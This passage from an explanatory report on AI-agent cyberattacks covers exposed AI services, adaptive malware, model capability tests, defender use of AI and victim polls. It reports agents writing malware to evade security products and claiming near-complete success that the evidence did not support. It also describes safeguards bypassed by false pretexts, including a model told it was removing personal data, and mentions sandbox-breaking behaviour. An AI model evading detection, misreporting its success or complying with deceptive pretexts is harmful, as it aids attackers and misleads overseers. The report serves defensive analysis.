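These numbers are invented, and assuming independence overstates the agent's number of victims, because weaknesses cluster in badly run organisations. If the same 1% of organisations had all 50 weaknesses, the agent would have no more victims than the worm. The true share must be between 1% and 39%, and no published survey seems to narrow that range much.

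Even in the generous case, checking for more weaknesses doesn't lower the cost per victim. An agent that checks the weaknesses one at a time and stops when it finds one makes about 39 checks per organisation on average, so it finds 39 times as many victims with 39 times as many checks. A wide range of weaknesses lets an attack continue for longer, but the operator still has to pay for each check.

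Attackers already commonly get in through stolen logins and compromised suppliers. Sophos describes how attackers used login tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot to get into the Salesforce systems of the chatbot's customers. In another case, attackers tampered with Nx Console, an add-on for programmers, to steal its users' credentials. Sophos doesn't attribute either attack to agents, but the cases show that one compromised supplier can expose many organisations.

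The best argument that agents can run out of victims is that they have mostly used familiar methods so far, as CISA found. They may be able to look for 50 weaknesses but still get most of their victims from three or four. In that case, fixing those few would limit agents much as patching limited worms.

### The new supply of exposed AI services

Organisations are also putting new software online quickly, much of it for running AI. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys's count of internet addresses with exposed AI software rose 63% in nine months, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. By comparison, the number of exposed industrial control systems rose about 4% in two and a half years.

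The agent program OpenClaw grew fastest. Its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports just over 54,000, citing Censys's October report. If that count is more recent and used the same method, the number of exposed panels fell by over a third within months, so forecasters shouldn't assume that the number of targets only grows.

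These services are attractive because they often hold logins for other systems. Censys counted 113,926 exposed copies of the most common one, the automation program n8n. Of the copies whose version was visible, 76.1% were running a version with at least one critical flaw.

The 76% figure is a poor estimate of how many systems an attacker could break into. In the campaign Unit 42 reconstructed, only about 8% of the copies the agent probed were vulnerable to the flaw it was trying to exploit, and it got into none of them. Sabin likewise notes that Censys's findings don't establish whether the exposed systems are exploitable. Using 76% instead of 8% would make the forecast number of compromises nearly ten times as high.

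Old software is also a steady source of targets. Censys followed four widely used business products from January 2024 to May 2026, and the oldest versions' share of each product changed by about one percentage point or less. The machines running these versions have probably been abandoned by their owners. An agent that is good at attacking neglected systems would have many targets, although an abandoned machine may contain nothing worth stealing.

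### Attacks that change after they fail

In the worms' growth equation, *K* is constant because every copy of a worm runs the same code. A script that fails against a machine will normally fail again, so retrying adds attempts but few compromises. An agent can try a different approach. If each one had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of five would work 41% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a well-run network will stop all five.

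Language models could already adapt in this way in early 2025. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of five web servers running different programs and told it to change the login code so that it copied users' passwords to an attacker. The same instructions worked on all five, though the model couldn't restart one server to put the change into effect. A conventional script would have needed a separate version for each program. But the researchers had already given the model access, so the test is evidence about what happens after a break-in.

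Sophos found a real attacker using agents to adapt to defenses before an attack. In May 2026, about a dozen agents were writing malware and testing it against Sophos and CrowdStrike security products on separate virtual machines. They produced nearly 80 modules, and Sophos estimates they did weeks of work in days. The operator later deployed ransomware. In their notes, the agents claimed almost complete success at avoiding detection, but Sophos didn't think the evidence supported this.

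This kind of adaptation would be hard to recognise in attack counts. The failed attempts happen in the attacker's own test environment, so victims see only the versions that worked. A ratio of failed attempts to compromises, such as GreyNoise's 105,000 to one, could then fall sharply even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

### Models that improve during the wave

Slammer's code never changed, and Mirai changed only when somebody rewrote part of it. The models inside attack frameworks can improve within months, and an operator can switch to a better one by changing one setting.

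The AI Security Institute's tests show how fast AI models' attack ability has been rising. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved Zero Energy, the hardest network so far, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in.

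GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is almost certainly above 75%, but 12 runs on one network are weak evidence about other networks. Thesis9 lists several reasons real attacks would be harder. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Models went from completing an easy network to reliably completing a hard one in under eight months. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

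Falling prices have a similar effect on volume. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an attacker with a fixed budget can afford twice as many targets about every three months. If they fall fivefold, doubling takes about five months. A growth rate measured in the first few months of a wave could therefore underestimate later growth even if no new attackers joined.

However, most attackers don't use the best available model. The operators of ARTEX consoles mostly preferred cheap Chinese ones. Sophos also found that fully autonomous intrusion campaigns remained unconfirmed at scale in 2026, and quoted another security company's view that fears of fully autonomous ransomware gangs were overstated. Test results are probably an early warning of what ordinary attackers could do later, but a poor guide to what they are doing now.

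### Cutting off the attacker's model

A forecast based on past scanning waves could be too high for AI agents that depend on a few companies. An AI company can close an attacker's account, which stops every agent running on it until the operator connects another model. Past waves had no equivalent limit. For example, nobody could switch off the Slammer worm from a central point.

Companies can also make their models refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get around this by lying. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues wanted a model to extract social security numbers from 83,741 scanned pages of government files, so they told it they were removing personal information. It refused to transcribe just 1,067 of the pages, or 1.3%. Their work did not involve hacking, but GTG-1002's operators used a similar trick when they told Claude they were security testers.

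Stricter filters would stop more attackers but also more legitimate users. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's. This could be true if the earlier filters mostly stopped harmless work, but the 55% figure doesn't show how many attackers either version stops.

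Open-weight models weaken all these controls. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where no company can read their requests or close their account. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading models. If the same gap holds for hacking, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could run on a home computer by the end of 2027. Epoch AI measured the gap on general tests, so the gap could be longer for attacks that take many hours.

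Closing accounts probably does most to delay attackers who want the best model. It is much less useful against those who are satisfied with last year's model or can buy another stolen key. Attackers also steal keys directly from AI software. Sophos describes attacks on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many AI models, within 36 hours of a flaw's disclosure. The attackers targeted the databases where LiteLLM stores keys.

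### Defenders have the same models

By mid-2026, defenders were using AI on a large scale to find flaws before attackers did. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high- or critical-severity flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos. The increase followed Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to use Mythos for defence.

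Disclosing a flaw helps defenders only if owners install the fix. In Censys's data, 5–9% of exposed copies of Jenkins, a tool for building software, moved to a newer version each month, and that rate changed little when a flaw became public. At that rate, half of them would upgrade in between seven months and just over a year. Owners of Cleo's file-transfer software upgraded even more slowly, at 1.9% a month, until a ransomware gang claimed to have attacked it. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo machines still online had a newer version.

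Attackers need only hours or days to exploit a disclosed flaw, so more disclosures could help them in the short term. CISA responded in June 2026 by cutting federal agencies' deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason. Almost immediately afterward, attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti's Sentry product within 24 hours of someone publishing sample code, so even a three-day deadline would have been too slow.

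Services that one company updates for everybody are in a much better position than machines that nobody maintains. If the company uses AI to find a flaw first, it can fix the flaw before outsiders hear about it. AI-assisted defence will probably widen the gap between the two groups, and average patching rates from earlier waves would then be misleading for both.

AI also helps defenders after an attack has started. Sophos reports that models cut investigations of known attack patterns from hours to minutes, but they don't replace the systems that first pick out one threat from billions of events. Most public tests measure offensive skills, so there is less systematic evidence on defence. In November 2026, GreyNoise launched an index that tests 46 models on 145 defensive problems, such as writing rules to detect an attack.

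### Has the number of victims risen?

If AI agents are cheaper and more adaptable than earlier attackers, they should eventually produce more victims. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares Epoch AI/Ipsos polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But in 2026, through mid-November, AI Hacking Incidents recorded 2.5 times as many published AI-assisted attacks per month as in 2025.

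The two results are compatible. The published cases number in the hundreds and often involve organisations, so they would hardly affect a poll of individuals. People also don't always know when someone has stolen their data. The polls are decent evidence against a large rise in attacks that ordinary people notice, but much weaker evidence about break-ins at companies. The polls came before most of the known ARTEX attacks, so the next one will be a better test.
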